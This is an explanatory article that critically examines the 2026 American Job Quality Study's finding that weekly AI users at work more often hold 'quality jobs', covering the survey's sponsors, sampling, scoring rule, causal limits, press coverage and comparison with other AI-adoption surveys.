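# The 2026 American Job Quality Study on who benefits from AI at work

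## The study and how it defines a quality job

The American Job Quality Study is a yearly survey, conducted by the polling company Gallup, of people who work for pay in the United States. In October 2026 its organisers reported that 28% of US employees use AI at work at least once a week, and that 52% of these weekly users hold what the study calls a quality job, compared with 32% of employees who never use AI at work. In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), Gallup interprets the benefits as uneven because employees who use AI report gains in speed and creativity but are more likely to have quality jobs already.

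The study identifies quality jobs using a points system with a pay threshold, a cut-off score and a condition that disqualifies a job regardless of its score. Gallup did not ask respondents whether they had a quality job. How much the October finding means depends partly on this system, and partly on who answered the survey and what such a survey can show.

### Who runs the study, and what they campaign for

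Jobs for the Future and the Families and Workers Fund lead and pay for the study, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Landmark study shows less than half of U.S. workers have a quality job* (2025). Jobs for the Future works with training providers, employers and policymakers to get people into better work. The Families and Workers Fund pools $130 million from 25 funders and says it aims for a more equitable economy. Gallup conducts the survey. The Gates Foundation has also given support, and *Gen Z's misery is real* (Lichtenberg, 2025) calls the first edition "Gates-backed".

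Susan Houseman, a senior economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, a nonpartisan centre in Michigan, directed the team that designed the research and wrote the questionnaire. The team includes Katharine Abraham of the University of Maryland, Erica Groshen, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and professors from MIT, Columbia and Chicago. The Upjohn Institute's *About the AJQS* traces the study to the Job Quality Measurement Initiative, in which more than 70 experts worked out how to measure jobs by more than their wages. That initiative ended in 2023. The Families and Workers Fund, in collaboration with the US Department of Labor, coordinated the foundations that paid for it.

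The scholars designed the questions but are not credited with writing up the first results. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025) lists staff of Jobs for the Future, the Fund and Gallup, plus one independent consultant, as its authors. It includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the funders or the research team.

This matters a little because the sponsors have a cause. Jobs for the Future's *Work With Us to Expand Quality Jobs* sets a 2033 target of quality jobs for 75 million Americans who face barriers to advancement, so the study measures what its lead sponsor campaigns for. CBS News' *60% of workers are unhappy with key aspects of their job* describes Jobs for the Future as an advocacy group that lobbies, and quotes Molly Blankenship, a director there and a contributor to the 2025 report, as saying that the data "confirms what we suspected". The organisation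 also had a position on AI before the October figures came out. Earlier in 2026, Ben Pring, who helps to run its centre on AI and the future of work, warned in a Jobs for the Future statement that "we risk widening gaps" unless workers get the tools and the voice they need. A finding that AI's benefits go to people who are already well placed fits that warning closely. Gallup has a commercial stake because it sells advice to employers, and the site menu above Jones's article lists AI adoption among the subjects on offer.

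A sponsor with a cause doesn't make a survey's numbers wrong. Such sponsors pay for a large share of social surveys, and this study's academic team, published questionnaire and published scoring rule are real safeguards. The Upjohn Institute's *Beyond the paycheck* (2026) reports that researchers can also download the data, so a critic who dislikes the definition of a quality job can try a different one on the 2025 answers. This check doesn't work for the AI finding, however, because of timing.

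### Two rounds of questions

Gallup surveyed 18,429 people in the first round, between 13 January and 25 February 2025, and the partners published the results on 16 October. The second round ran from 26 January to 24 March 2026 and covered 17,874 employed adults aged 18 to 75, as Peck (2026) reported in *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs*. More than 11,000 people answered both rounds, according to Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026). Gallup released the AI results on 6 October 2026 and the full second report on 22 October. The organisers plan a third round for 2027.

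The study is two years old, but all its data on AI users come from answers collected in one winter. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) attributed the AI figures, including the 54% of employees who have not used AI at work, to "a two-year study", but the first round did not ask whether respondents used AI. The Upjohn Institute's *The American Job Quality Study (AJQS) 2025 Questionnaire and Constructed Variables* (2026) reproduces all 68 numbered questions from that round. They mention AI only as an example of new technology, in a pair of questions about how much say workers have over such technology and how much they should have.

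Gallup drew its sample from its standing panel, whose members it recruits at random, mostly from lists of postal addresses, and from a new random sample of addresses. People filled in the survey themselves, on the web or on paper. Random sampling makes this much better than an open online poll, which anyone who sees the link can answer.

Some groups still respond more readily than others, so Gallup weighted the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matched the country's workers on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, as measured by the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. These characteristics do not include occupation or industry. If office staff answer surveys more readily than warehouse staff of the same age, education and so on, the weights would not correct for it. That could affect the results on AI use, which varies widely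 by type of work, though the size of any error is hard to guess.

The margin of error for the full 2025 sample is plus or minus one percentage point at the 95% confidence level. If Gallup repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 samples would give a result within one point of the true figure. The margin is larger for smaller groups.

| Group in the 2025 survey | People | Margin of error (points) |
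|---|---|---|
| All workers | 18,429 | ±1.0 |
| Employees | 15,968 | ±1.0 |
| Full-time employees | 12,820 | ±1.1 |
| Part-time employees | 2,560 | ±2.7 |
| White employees | 10,389 | ±1.2 |
| Hispanic employees | 2,176 | ±3.0 |
| Black employees | 1,792 | ±3.3 |
| Asian employees | 703 | ±4.6 |

These margins are wider than the textbook formula for a purely random sample gives, presumably because weighting reduces precision. For 1,792 people, the formula gives about 2.3 points, while Gallup reports 3.3. The margins cover only the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. Gallup notes that misleading wording or people who never reply can add other errors.

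Participants in 2025 had to have worked for pay in the past seven days, even for an hour. This includes part-timers, freelancers, gig workers and people paid in cash, whom many labour surveys miss or misclassify. The Upjohn Institute describes follow-up questions that identify, for instance, independent contractors who first say that a company employs them. People with several jobs answered about the one that takes the most hours.

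The same entry rule excludes everyone without work. Someone who lost their job to AI in 2025 and had not found another by the following winter would not be among the 17,874, which would make the study's picture of AI and job quality more favorable. The survey includes the self-employed, but most of the 2025 report and the 52% and 32% figures from 2026 cover only employees, meaning people who get a W-2 tax form from an employer.

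### The five dimensions

The study rates every job on five dimensions. Gallup's 2025 report sets a minimum threshold for each, which, in shortened form, comes to this:

| Dimension | What a worker must report |
|---|---|
| Financial well-being | Earnings of at least $5,287.50 a month before tax, for full-time workers; some paid time off, for employees; confidence that they could keep the job if they perform adequately and the economy does not change |
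| Workplace culture and safety | No serious work injury or illness in the past year, or else a clear sense of being safe now; respect, support and belonging; no discrimination, bullying or harassment |
| Growth and development opportunities | Chances of promotion, where that applies; training, mentorship or education in the past 12 months; a job that lets them learn new things |
| Agency and voice | About as much influence as they think they should have over pay and benefits, working conditions and new technology |
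| Work structure and autonomy | A schedule they know two weeks ahead, steady hours and some control over both; freedom in how they work, varied tasks, enough time and a bearable pace |

The pay threshold is three times the federal poverty level for a family of two, or $63,450 a year. It does not change with household size or local living costs. Gallup collected earnings in bands, and the threshold falls within the monthly band of $5,001 to $6,000, so a worker in that band could be above or below it. Part-time workers who earn less can still meet the pay standard if, for example, they are not in financial distress and do not want more hours to make ends meet.

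The study measures agency and voice by a "voice gap", the difference between the influence workers have and the influence they think they should have. The measure depends on expectations as much as on power, so someone with no say over pay who wants none has no gap. Expectations probably differ between a consultant and a cleaner. The Upjohn Institute reported that in 2025, 69% of employees had less influence over pay and benefits than they thought they should, 55% reported limited input on new technology, and 48% had too little say over working conditions.

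Gallup explained in a separate article on scheduling that a schedule is stable if hours vary by no more than 25% over a month, unless the worker chooses a larger change. It defined control as having input into at least two aspects of the schedule, such as which days to work. A schedule is low-quality if the worker has no control over it and it is either unpredictable or unstable. In 2025, 62% of employees lacked a predictable, stable schedule.

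A few of these items involve AI directly. A worker whose employer trained them on a chatbot last year can answer yes to the training question and will quite likely agree that the job lets them learn new things, and both answers count towards a quality job. New technology is also one of the three areas in the voice gap, with AI tools as a named example. The measure itself could therefore account for some of the link between AI use and job quality, but probably only a small part, since pay, safety and schedules have no such overlap.

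The published documents also differ on which training counts. According to the appendix of the 2025 report, training counts if the employer offered it or paid for it, but the matching item in the questionnaire that the Upjohn Institute published is about training "that you paid for yourself". One of the two is presumably a mistake, and anyone who recalculates the scores will have to decide which.

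### From answers to a label

Gallup scores each job on every dimension as 1 (high), 2 (medium) or 3 (low), then takes the unweighted average, so lower is better. A quality job must average below 1.67, which is a third of the way from 1 to 3. A job that scores low on financial well-being cannot be a quality job, whatever its average. Gallup leaves a job unclassified if the respondent answered too few questions to get a score on at least three dimensions. This happened to 177 people in 2025, less than 1% of the sample.

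Dana is an invented worker who handles insurance claims full time at a hospital. Dana earns $6,200 a month with paid holidays and feels secure in the job, so financial well-being is high and scores 1. The office is safe and the colleagues are decent, which also scores 1. Dana works the same hours every week, decides how to organise the work and has time to finish it, which scores another 1. Dana had some training last year but has no higher position to move into. If that makes growth medium, it scores 2. Dana would like a lot of say over pay but has none, and learned about the new claims software on the day it arrived. If that makes voice low, it scores 3. The five scores add up to 8, for an average of 1.6, so Dana has a quality job.

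If the hospital paid $4,800 instead, and this lowered Dana's financial well-being from high to medium, the total would be 9 and the average 1.8. Dana's job would no longer be a quality job, though nothing else about it had changed. If the financial score fell to low, the veto would disqualify the job even with a perfect score on everything else.

The appendix gives one threshold for each dimension but not the line between medium and low. An outsider can therefore work out a job's label from its five scores, but can't fully work out those scores from the worker's answers.

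With five scores the total has to be 8 or less, which allows some combinations and rules out others:

| Scores on the five dimensions | Average | Quality job? |
|---|---|---|
| Four high, one low | 1.4 | Yes, unless the low is financial |
| Three high, two medium | 1.4 | Yes |
| Three high, one medium, one low | 1.6 | Yes, unless the low is financial |
| Two high, three medium | 1.6 | Yes |
| Three high, two low | 1.8 | No |
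| One high, four medium | 1.8 | No |
| Five medium | 2.0 | No |

Most readers have seen a slightly different definition. The body of the 2025 report and the Upjohn Institute's announcement define a quality job as one that reaches the minimum threshold on at least three of the five dimensions. If reaching the threshold means scoring high, a job with two high and three medium scores reaches only two thresholds but qualifies under the averaging rule, while a job with three high and two low scores reaches three and doesn't qualify. If it means scoring medium or better, a job with five medium scores reaches every threshold but still doesn't qualify under the averaging rule. "Three of five" is a fair shorthand for the typical case, but the appendix is the better guide to what Gallup did because it describes an actual calculation.

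The quality-job label splits a continuous scale in two, so jobs just on either side of the cutoff can differ by a single step on one dimension. In the AI comparison, 52% and 32% are the shares of employees in each group whose jobs meet the cutoff. These figures do not show how far apart the groups' average scores are. If many jobs score close to the cutoff, a modest shift in scores could produce the 20-point gap.

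The definition also counts pay twice, because pay is part of the average and low pay alone can disqualify a job. Any group that earns more will therefore tend to have more quality jobs, almost by definition.

Gallup used workers' answers to several dozen questions about pay, hours and treatment to determine whether they had quality jobs. Some news coverage wrongly presented the results as workers' own assessments of their jobs. Peck wrote that about four in ten workers "say that they have a decent job", and CBS said in a headline that 60% were "unhappy" with key aspects of theirs. The label is loosely related to job satisfaction. In 2025, 58% of employees in quality jobs rated their satisfaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 23% of those in other jobs.

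The definition of a quality job probably did not change in 2026. Gallup's page for the second edition lists the same five dimensions, described in the same words, and presents the overall result as holding "for the second year in a row", which would make little sense if the definition had changed. The page does not restate the cut-offs. The pay cut-off may well have risen in dollars, since the government revises the poverty level every year and a cut-off at three times that level would be somewhat higher in 2026.

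### How many workers have one

In 2026, 41% of US workers had quality jobs. Peck described this share as "unchanged from 2025", although the figure in the 2025 report was 40%.

The most likely explanation is that a one-point change is too small to count. Each year's figure has a margin of error of about one point, and the margin on the difference between two years is larger, roughly 1.4 points if the samples were separate and somewhat less if many of the same people answered twice. Rounding can also turn a very small difference into a full point, since 40.4% becomes 40% and 40.6% becomes 41%. The partners round freely. Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) still says 60% of workers lack quality jobs, although 41% with them would leave 59%, and Gallup's page gives the share as "2 in 5". Gallup may instead have recalculated the 2025 figure as 41%, but its 2026 page mentions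 no revision.

The detailed breakdown by sex, race, education and age dates from 2025 and covers employees, of whom 39% had quality jobs.

| Employees, 2025 | Share in quality jobs |
|---|---|
| Men | 45% |
| Women | 34% |
| Asian | 46% |
| White | 42% |
| Black, Hispanic, multiracial, Middle Eastern or North African | 33% or less |
| Graduate degree | 54% |
| Bachelor's degree | 47% |
| Associate degree | 35% |
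| Some college | 33% |
| High school or less | 28% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 29% |

The widest gap in the table is the 26 points between employees with a graduate degree and those who stopped at high school. The gap between weekly AI users and non-users is 20 points. Most age groups above 24 are about ten points ahead of the youngest. The gap between industries is about as wide as the one for education, with 53% in professional services and 26% in both retail and warehousing.

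Fewer details have been published for 2026. Peck reported that older workers and people with advanced degrees were again more likely to have good jobs. Jobs for the Future reported that 36% of people with a record of arrest or incarceration had good jobs, as did 31% of people who had been in jail or prison.

In 2025, workers who are not W-2 employees were more likely to have quality jobs (46%) than employees were (39%). Gallup remarked that this may seem counterintuitive, given how many of them lack benefits and steady hours. Part of the explanation may be that the study's definition has fewer requirements for these workers. The paid-time-off requirement applies only to employees, promotion counts only "when applicable", and people who set their own hours need not know their schedule two weeks ahead.

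### What a survey like this can show

The American Job Quality Study is a panel survey for most of its questions, which means it returns to the same people in later years and can show which of two things came first. By following the same employees, it found that 15% of those who were not in quality jobs in 2025 were working for a different employer a year later, compared with 8% of those in quality jobs. On AI use, the study has data from only one survey so far, so it can show that two things go together at one moment but not which came first.

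A little over 11,000 of the original 18,429 participants, or about 60%, answered again in 2026. The rest may differ from them, because people who have moved, changed jobs or lost their work are often the hardest to reach again. New participants brought the 2026 sample back up to size, but they have no 2025 answers to compare.

Gallup could use the panel to study AI's effect before the 2027 round. It knows which of those 11,000 people used AI weekly in early 2026 and what their jobs were like in early 2025. If the 2026 weekly users were already well ahead on job quality in 2025, any AI use they added over the following year cannot explain that lead. This test would be imperfect because many of them may already have been using AI in 2025, when Gallup did not ask about it. If the third round repeats the AI question, Gallup could run a better test by checking whether the jobs of people who took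 up AI between 2026 and 2027 improved more than those of similar people who did not.

Even knowing which came first does not show that one caused the other. Young workers change employers often (23% of Generation Z workers did so within the year, according to Jobs for the Future), and they are also less likely to have quality jobs, so age probably explains some of the difference between 15% and 8%. Changing employers and lacking a quality job are associated, meaning that they occur together more often than chance would predict. One causes the other only if changing it would change the other.

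The study's partners have not always distinguished correlation from causation. Gallup's reports mostly use careful words such as "linked to", but Jobs for the Future says on its campaign page that its research with the study "shows that quality jobs boost economic resilience and competitiveness". The study has only correlations, which cannot show this. In 2026, for example, 51% of people in quality jobs reported better health, against 35% of the others, according to Peck. Good jobs may well keep people healthy, but healthy people may also find it easier to get and keep good jobs. The survey records health and job quality at the same time, so its results are consistent with both explanations.

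The finding about AI has the same ambiguity, and the main worry is selection. Weekly users and non-users may have differed before any of them used AI, in ways that also affect what kind of job they have. Any part of the 20-point gap that comes from those differences is not an effect of AI.

Education is one example of how this could work. In 2025, roughly 50% of employees with at least a bachelor's degree had quality jobs, compared with roughly 31% of those without one. Suppose, using invented shares, that 80% of weekly AI users and 30% of non-users have a degree. Even if AI had no effect on anyone's job, about 46% of users and 37% of non-users would have quality jobs. That gap of more than nine points is close to half of the real one.

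Even if every weekly user had a degree and no non-user did, the same calculation would give a gap of 19 points, just short of 20. The split between graduates and everyone else therefore cannot by itself explain the whole difference, and realistically it would explain much less. Occupation, seniority and pay could each widen the gap, but they overlap heavily with education and with one another, so their contributions cannot simply be added up.

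## What the study found about AI users

Chalfant reported that in the 2026 round, 54% of US employees had not used AI at work and 28% were using it at least weekly. The other 18% presumably use it less often, though a few may have skipped the question.

It is slightly unclear who counts as a non-user. Chalfant describes non-users as employees who "haven't used it at work", while Gallup writes of "those who never use it". Someone who tried a chatbot on two reports in 2024, disliked it and gave up has used AI at work, but could fairly say they never use it. Such people probably don't change the 54% much, but they matter more for the benefits users report, which depend on whether people who found AI useless count as users.

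Peck wrote, citing Gallup, that AI use is more common in the better jobs that college graduates typically hold. *AI at Work* (2026), a separate poll by Ipsos and the progressive policy group Groundwork Collaborative, found that 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers use AI at least once a month. Three in ten workers in that poll use AI weekly, close to the study's 28%. The polls agree less on non-users. About half of the workers in the Groundwork poll who earn under $50,000 and have no degree never use AI at work, but the study's figure for all employees is even higher. The weekly figures are probably more reliable, since people remember a habit better than whether they once tried something.

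### The gap among 1,000 employees

The study's central comparison is between weekly AI users, 52% of whom hold quality jobs, and non-users, 32% of whom do. In a group of 1,000 employees matching the survey, about 146 of the 280 weekly users and 173 of the 540 non-users would hold quality jobs. If 41% of the whole group hold quality jobs, then about 91 of the 180 occasional users do.

| Per 1,000 employees | In a quality job | Not in one | Total |
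|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 146 | 134 | 280 |
| Occasional users (by subtraction) | 91 | 89 | 180 |
| Non-users | 173 | 367 | 540 |
| All | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The totals are approximate because the 41% covers all workers, including the self-employed, while the AI figures cover only employees. In 2025, the share was 39% for employees and 40% for all workers. If the 2026 share for employees is 40%, the split among occasional users becomes 81 to 99, and the rows for weekly users and non-users do not change.

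Of the 410 people in quality jobs, 146 (about 36%) use AI at work every week, compared with 134 of the 590 people without quality jobs (about 23%). People in quality jobs are therefore roughly one and a half times as likely to be weekly users. But more of them have never used AI at work (173, or 42%) than use it weekly.

The 20-point gap is too large to be an accident of sampling. If employees made up the same share of the sample as in 2025, about 15,500 of them answered, including roughly 4,300 weekly users and 8,400 non-users. If weighting also widens the margins of error as much as it did in Gallup's 2025 figures, they are about two points for the 52% and one and a half for the 32%. The gap could then be off by two or three points.

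A narrow majority of people who use AI every week hold quality jobs, and with a margin of error of two points, the real share could be half. Nearly half of weekly users (134 of every 280) work in jobs that fall short of a minimum standard, so the group is not uniformly a comfortable elite.

If non-users had quality jobs at the same rate as weekly users, 281 of them would have one instead of 173. Even then, only about 52% of all employees would have a quality job. The gap between users and non-users is large compared with most gaps between groups of workers, but it accounts for a fairly small part of what the study counts as poor job quality.

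The estimate for occasional users is the least precise in the table. Roughly 45% to 51% of them hold quality jobs, depending on the true share for employees, and rounding in the published figures could move that by a few more points. Even so, they look closer to weekly users than to non-users. If frequent use made jobs better, weekly users would probably be well ahead of people who open a chatbot twice a month. A large gap between non-users and everyone else fits better with the idea that any AI use is a sign of a certain kind of job, probably a desk job. This is a guess based on a remainder calculated from other figures, and a published figure for occasional users would be much better evidence.

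### What users say they gain

Employees who use AI at work report gains in speed and creativity, according to Jones. *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits* (Revell, 2026) describes the same results among regular users, including finding creative solutions.

These two descriptions don't quite cover the same people. "Employees who use AI at work" could include someone who used it once last month, who would not count as a "regular" user. The difference affects the size of any reported gain, because people tend to stop using tools that don't help them. Suppose 100 employees try AI and it speeds up the work of 60, who all keep using it every week. Of the other 40, 30 stop and 10 keep using it weekly, perhaps because a manager expects it. A survey of weekly users would then find that 60 out of 70, or 86%, report working faster, while a survey of everyone who had tried AI would find 60%.

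Self-reported gains are still informative. Workers know things about their tasks that payroll records don't show, such as whether a first draft now comes easily or a dull chore has gone. There is hardly any other way to measure creativity in everyday work. Respondents also judge AI's benefits separately. In the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, 81% of people who had used generative AI agreed that it saves them time, but only 52% agreed that it improved quality. Their answers therefore probably reflect real experience rather than general approval of AI.

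A statement about speed is harder to trust as a measurement. A worker who says that AI made a report faster to write has to estimate how long it would have taken without AI, and that estimate can easily be wrong. It is easy to remember a page of text appearing in seconds and to forget the time spent checking and correcting it, which comes in small pieces. Experimenters can avoid this problem by timing the work and using a comparison group, but Gallup can't do that with a questionnaire.

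The gains may also be small. Gallup concluded from a separate survey of the US workforce that many workers see the benefits in individual tasks rather than across their workplace, and that relatively few say AI has fundamentally changed how their organisation gets work done. A worker who reports a speed gain could be writing emails in four minutes instead of nine or finishing a week's analysis in a day.

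Whether working faster with AI improves a job also depends on who keeps the time saved. A quality job is supposed to have a bearable pace, and the Upjohn Institute's copy of the 2025 questionnaire has an item on whether the job "requires that you work very fast". A claims handler who clears twelve files by noon instead of eight benefits if the target stays at eight. If the employer raises the target to twelve, the same person could report both a speed gain from AI and a worse job in the same survey.

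### What "unevenly distributed" could mean

Jones's headline could mean at least three things: that AI users are more likely than non-users to hold quality jobs, that users in quality jobs gain more from AI than users in other jobs do, or, most worryingly, that AI is widening the gap between good jobs and bad ones. The 52% and 32% figures support the first claim, but they don't measure how much each user gains or whether the gap is widening.

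Jones writes in the summary that the benefits are uneven, "as AI users are more likely to already hold quality jobs". This is reasonable as far as it goes. If AI users benefit and are more likely to hold quality jobs, the benefits go more often to people in those jobs.

How uneven the benefits are depends on a number that the comparison leaves out. If every weekly user saved one hour a week, and we ignore occasional users, the 1,000 employees would save 280 hours a week. People in quality jobs, who make up 41% of employees, would get 146 of those hours, or 52%. That split is uneven, though many would call it mild.

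If users in quality jobs save two hours each and other users save one, people in quality jobs get 292 of the 426 hours saved, or 69%. If users in quality jobs instead save one hour each and other users save two, people in quality jobs get 146 of the 414 hours saved, or 35%, which is less than their share of the workforce.

| Hours saved per weekly user (invented) | Share going to people in quality jobs |
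|---|---|
| One in quality jobs, one in other jobs | 52% |
| Two in quality jobs, one in other jobs | 69% |
| One in quality jobs, two in other jobs | 35% |

All three rows are consistent with the published 52% and 32%, but the headline is wrong in the last row. The claim that AI's benefits go disproportionately to people with good jobs therefore needs evidence on how much each user gains, as well as on who uses AI.

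In its separate workforce survey, Gallup found that most employees who use AI say it makes them more productive, and that leaders and knowledge workers, whose everyday tasks suit the tools, are especially likely to say so. This suggests that the true figure is nearer to 69% than to 35%, but the evidence is weak because the survey sorts people by role rather than by job quality and relies on workers' own estimates. Gallup could get a better answer without a new survey by splitting employees who use AI by whether they hold a quality job and comparing how many in each group report working faster.

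Testing the claim that AI widens the gap requires data on change over time, and the only such data available is the national share of workers with quality jobs, which was 40% in 2025 and 41% in 2026. This small change doesn't rule out that AI is improving its users' jobs, because the comparison can't reliably detect even a strong effect. If AI caused the entire 20-point gap and weekly use rose by eight points between the two rounds (an invented figure), the national share would have risen by 1.6 points. The margin of error for comparing the two years is up to about 1.4 points, so an effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise, and a more realistic, smaller effect would be undetectable.

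### Whether the job or the AI use came first

The published comparison counts all weekly AI users in quality jobs in the same way, whether the job came first, the AI use came first or both came at once. For example, an accountant might have held a secure, well-paid job for years before the firm bought AI licences for the whole office. A call-centre agent might have learned to use a chatbot at home, begun writing better reports than anyone else on the team and won a promotion to analyst. A programmer might have left a chaotic start-up for a bank that happened to offer both regular hours and AI tools.

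How much of the gap AI caused depends on how common each history is. If nearly all weekly users resemble the accountant or the programmer, then AI has done little for their job quality, and about 146 of the 280 would hold quality jobs without it. If AI accounts for the whole gap, then without it about 90 would hold quality jobs, matching the non-users' rate of 32%, and AI would have added the other 56. The published figures fit any number from zero to 56. They also fit numbers outside that range, since AI could have made some users' jobs worse, in which case the gap would have been wider without it.

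Jones's summary is closer to the accountant's case, since the word "already" suggests that the quality job came before the AI use. That order is probably right for many people, but the 52% and 32% figures show only that these employees had quality jobs and used AI in the same winter.

Even a single round can help show the order of events, because the questionnaire includes a question on how long people have worked in their main job, with answers ranging up to ten years or more. Employees with six or more years in the same job started it well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so skill with a chatbot did not get them the job. If weekly users are about as far ahead of non-users among these employees as among recent hires, the call-centre agent's route into a better job is not the main explanation. This comparison would not rule out that AI improved a job someone already had, through a pay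 rise or a freer schedule.

The 2025 questionnaire also covers occupation (23 groups), industry, employer size and days worked from home. An analyst could use these items to compare weekly users with non-users who do the same kind of work for employers of the same size. The gap would presumably shrink, and the size of the change would help show how much of the gap is due to selection. If the partners release the second-round data, as they did for the first round, outside researchers will be able to run this comparison.

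### How the press reported it

News coverage got the basic numbers right, and most of its errors were claims that went beyond them. According to Revell's headline, workers who use AI "are seeing major benefits" but "a gap is emerging". The benefits are what users say they have noticed, and "major" is the headline's own word. "Emerging" is a bigger problem because it implies that the gap was once smaller. The study has measured AI use only once, so the 20-point gap could be growing, shrinking or stable. The article's summary also refers to "a stark gap in who benefits most", which is a claim about how much different users gain. The comparison between users and non-users cannot support it.

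Chalfant wrote that AI's benefits have so far been "concentrated among those likely to hold upper-level positions". "Concentrated" is a strong word when 134 of every 280 weekly users are outside quality jobs. Gallup also didn't measure whether users held upper-level positions. The definition of a quality job has no requirement about rank, and the 2025 questionnaire has no question on seniority or on whether the respondent supervises anyone. The closest category is "Management" in the list of occupations, which covers both a sandwich shop manager and a bank's finance chief.

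Dana, the invented claims worker with decent pay, regular hours and no higher post to move into, has a quality job near the bottom of an office hierarchy. A vice-president with a bullying boss and a schedule that changes every week may well not have one. The four in ten workers with quality jobs cannot all be near the top. The 52% figure is therefore about job quality, not rank. Chalfant's guess about seniority is still sensible, since the pay threshold favours senior staff, who probably use AI more.

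Peck stayed closer to the results in reporting that AI use is more common in better jobs. But Peck then calls these "the workers stressed that AI will replace them", and ends the article by saying that people with good jobs worry about losing them to AI. Peck gives no figure for this, and other polls suggest the opposite. In the Groundwork survey, 10% of workers earning under $50,000 believed that AI would replace their jobs altogether, compared with 5% of high earners. The Federal Reserve found that people who had used generative AI were more likely to expect it to improve their careers than to worry that it would replace their jobs, and that non-users were less positive. Some workers with good jobs are surely anxious, and a person can expect to benefit from AI and still worry about it, but as far as these polls show, fear of replacement is more common among the low-paid.

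## Other surveys of AI use and time saved

No other large survey of AI at work uses the study's definition of a quality job, so none can confirm its finding that 52% of weekly AI users and 32% of non-users have one. The study's broader claim is that AI's benefits go disproportionately to workers who are already well placed. If that means workers with degrees, high pay or senior posts, all the surveys that break down their results this way support it. The surveys differ much more on how many people use AI at work, with results from 21% to 62%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions asked.

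Gallup also surveys US employees every quarter, separately from the American Job Quality Study, and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports the results for February 2026. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest of the other surveys, a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults, to estimate who saves time with AI and how much. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* gives the exact questions and answers from a far smaller poll for Groundwork Collaborative.

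The Federal Reserve also asked about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) in its 2025 household survey, and the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming publish quarterly results from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of people aged 18 to 64, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked workers a differently worded question in September 2025.

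| Survey | Dates | Sample | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Job Quality Study | 26 January to 24 March 2026 | 17,874 workers aged 18 to 75; AI figures cover employees only | At least weekly | 28% |
| Gallup, quarterly | 4 to 19 February 2026 | 23,717 employees of organisations | A few times a week or more; a few times a year or more | 28%; 50% |
| Gallup, quarterly | August 2026 | Employees of organisations | The same | 32%; 53% |
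| Northeastern (Lazer and colleagues) | 21 June to 11 August 2026 | 20,275 workers among 38,375 adults, online, not a random sample | At least once a month | 45% |
| Groundwork and Ipsos | 11 to 16 June 2026 | 1,309 employed people among 1,533 in the workforce, aged 18 to 75 | A few times a week or more; at all | 29%; 62% |
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | US workers | Ever, for any of 11 tasks; in the last week | 55%; about 39% |
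| Real-Time Population Survey (Bick and colleagues) | Second quarter of 2026 | Employed people aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job; in the last week | 45%; 39% |
| Federal Reserve | 2025 | Workers aged 18 and over | Generative AI in the past month | 25% |
| Pew Research Center | 2 to 8 September 2025 | 5,010 workers | At least some of their work is done with AI | 21% |

### How current the 28% was

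Gallup's February survey took place during the roughly eight weeks of the study's second round, and weekly AI use was 28% in both. The match is reassuring, but the two surveys are not independent. Gallup ran both, drew on the same standing panel and weighted the answers on the same characteristics, so any bias in who joins that panel would probably affect both results.

The study's figure of 28% for weekly AI use describes the previous winter, and Gallup's own quarterly surveys had found higher use by the time it published the figure in October. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* put weekly use at 30% in the second quarter, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* put it at 32% in August, about four points above the study's figure. In August of the previous year it was 23%, according to beSpacific's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

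A four-point increase means 40 more weekly users per 1,000 employees, enough to affect the comparison of job quality as well. In early 2026, about 146 of every 280 weekly users held quality jobs. If none of the 40 new users did, the share among weekly users would fall from 52% to 46%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 58%. Both figures assume that nobody gave up AI or changed jobs. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but the 20-point gap could have changed by several points before the results were published.

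The two Gallup surveys agree less well on non-users. EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) gives the quarterly survey's question on how often people use AI in their role, which has seven possible answers, from "daily" to "less than once per year" and "never". In February, half of employees chose "a few times a year" or more often, so at most half can have chosen "never", whereas 54% in the study had not used AI at work. Ipsos got only 36% for "never", probably because it also offered "rarely", which 23% chose.

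The study may thus count some light users as non-users, which could lead it to understate the gap in quality jobs between non-users and weekly users. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a third of the study's non-users have used AI now and then, and that 40% of these people hold quality jobs. Then 28% of the remaining non-users would hold quality jobs, not 32%, and the gap between them and weekly users would be 24 points.

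### Why the rates differ

A single poll can give very different figures for AI use, depending on how often people must use it to be counted. In the Ipsos results, 17% of employed people use AI at work every day, 29% at least a few times a week, 39% at least a few times a month, and 62% at all.

Estimates also depend on the recall period, because asking whether people used AI last week gives a higher figure than asking about their weekly habits. In a Census Bureau survey, 55% of workers reported having used AI for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70% of those had used it in the previous week, which makes about 39% of all workers. The Real-Time Population Survey also found that 39% had used it in the previous week. Over the same months, Gallup found that between 28% and 30% used it a few times a week or more. A last-week question counts anyone who used AI even once that week, including some irregular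 users. If 100 people each use AI in one week out of four, about 25 of them will have used it in the week before the survey. Gallup also has no option between "a few times a week" and "a few times a month", so someone who uses AI every Monday has no obvious answer to choose.

Three surveys run close together in the third quarter of 2025 show the effect of wording most clearly. Pew found that 21% of workers did at least some of their work with AI. Gallup found that 23% of employees used AI a few times a week and 45% a few times a year, and the Real-Time Population Survey found that 37% of employed people used generative AI for their job. Pew's question is stricter than the others because it asks how much of a person's work involves AI. A teacher who used a chatbot to word one awkward email might truthfully answer "yes" to the other two questions and "not much" to Pew's.

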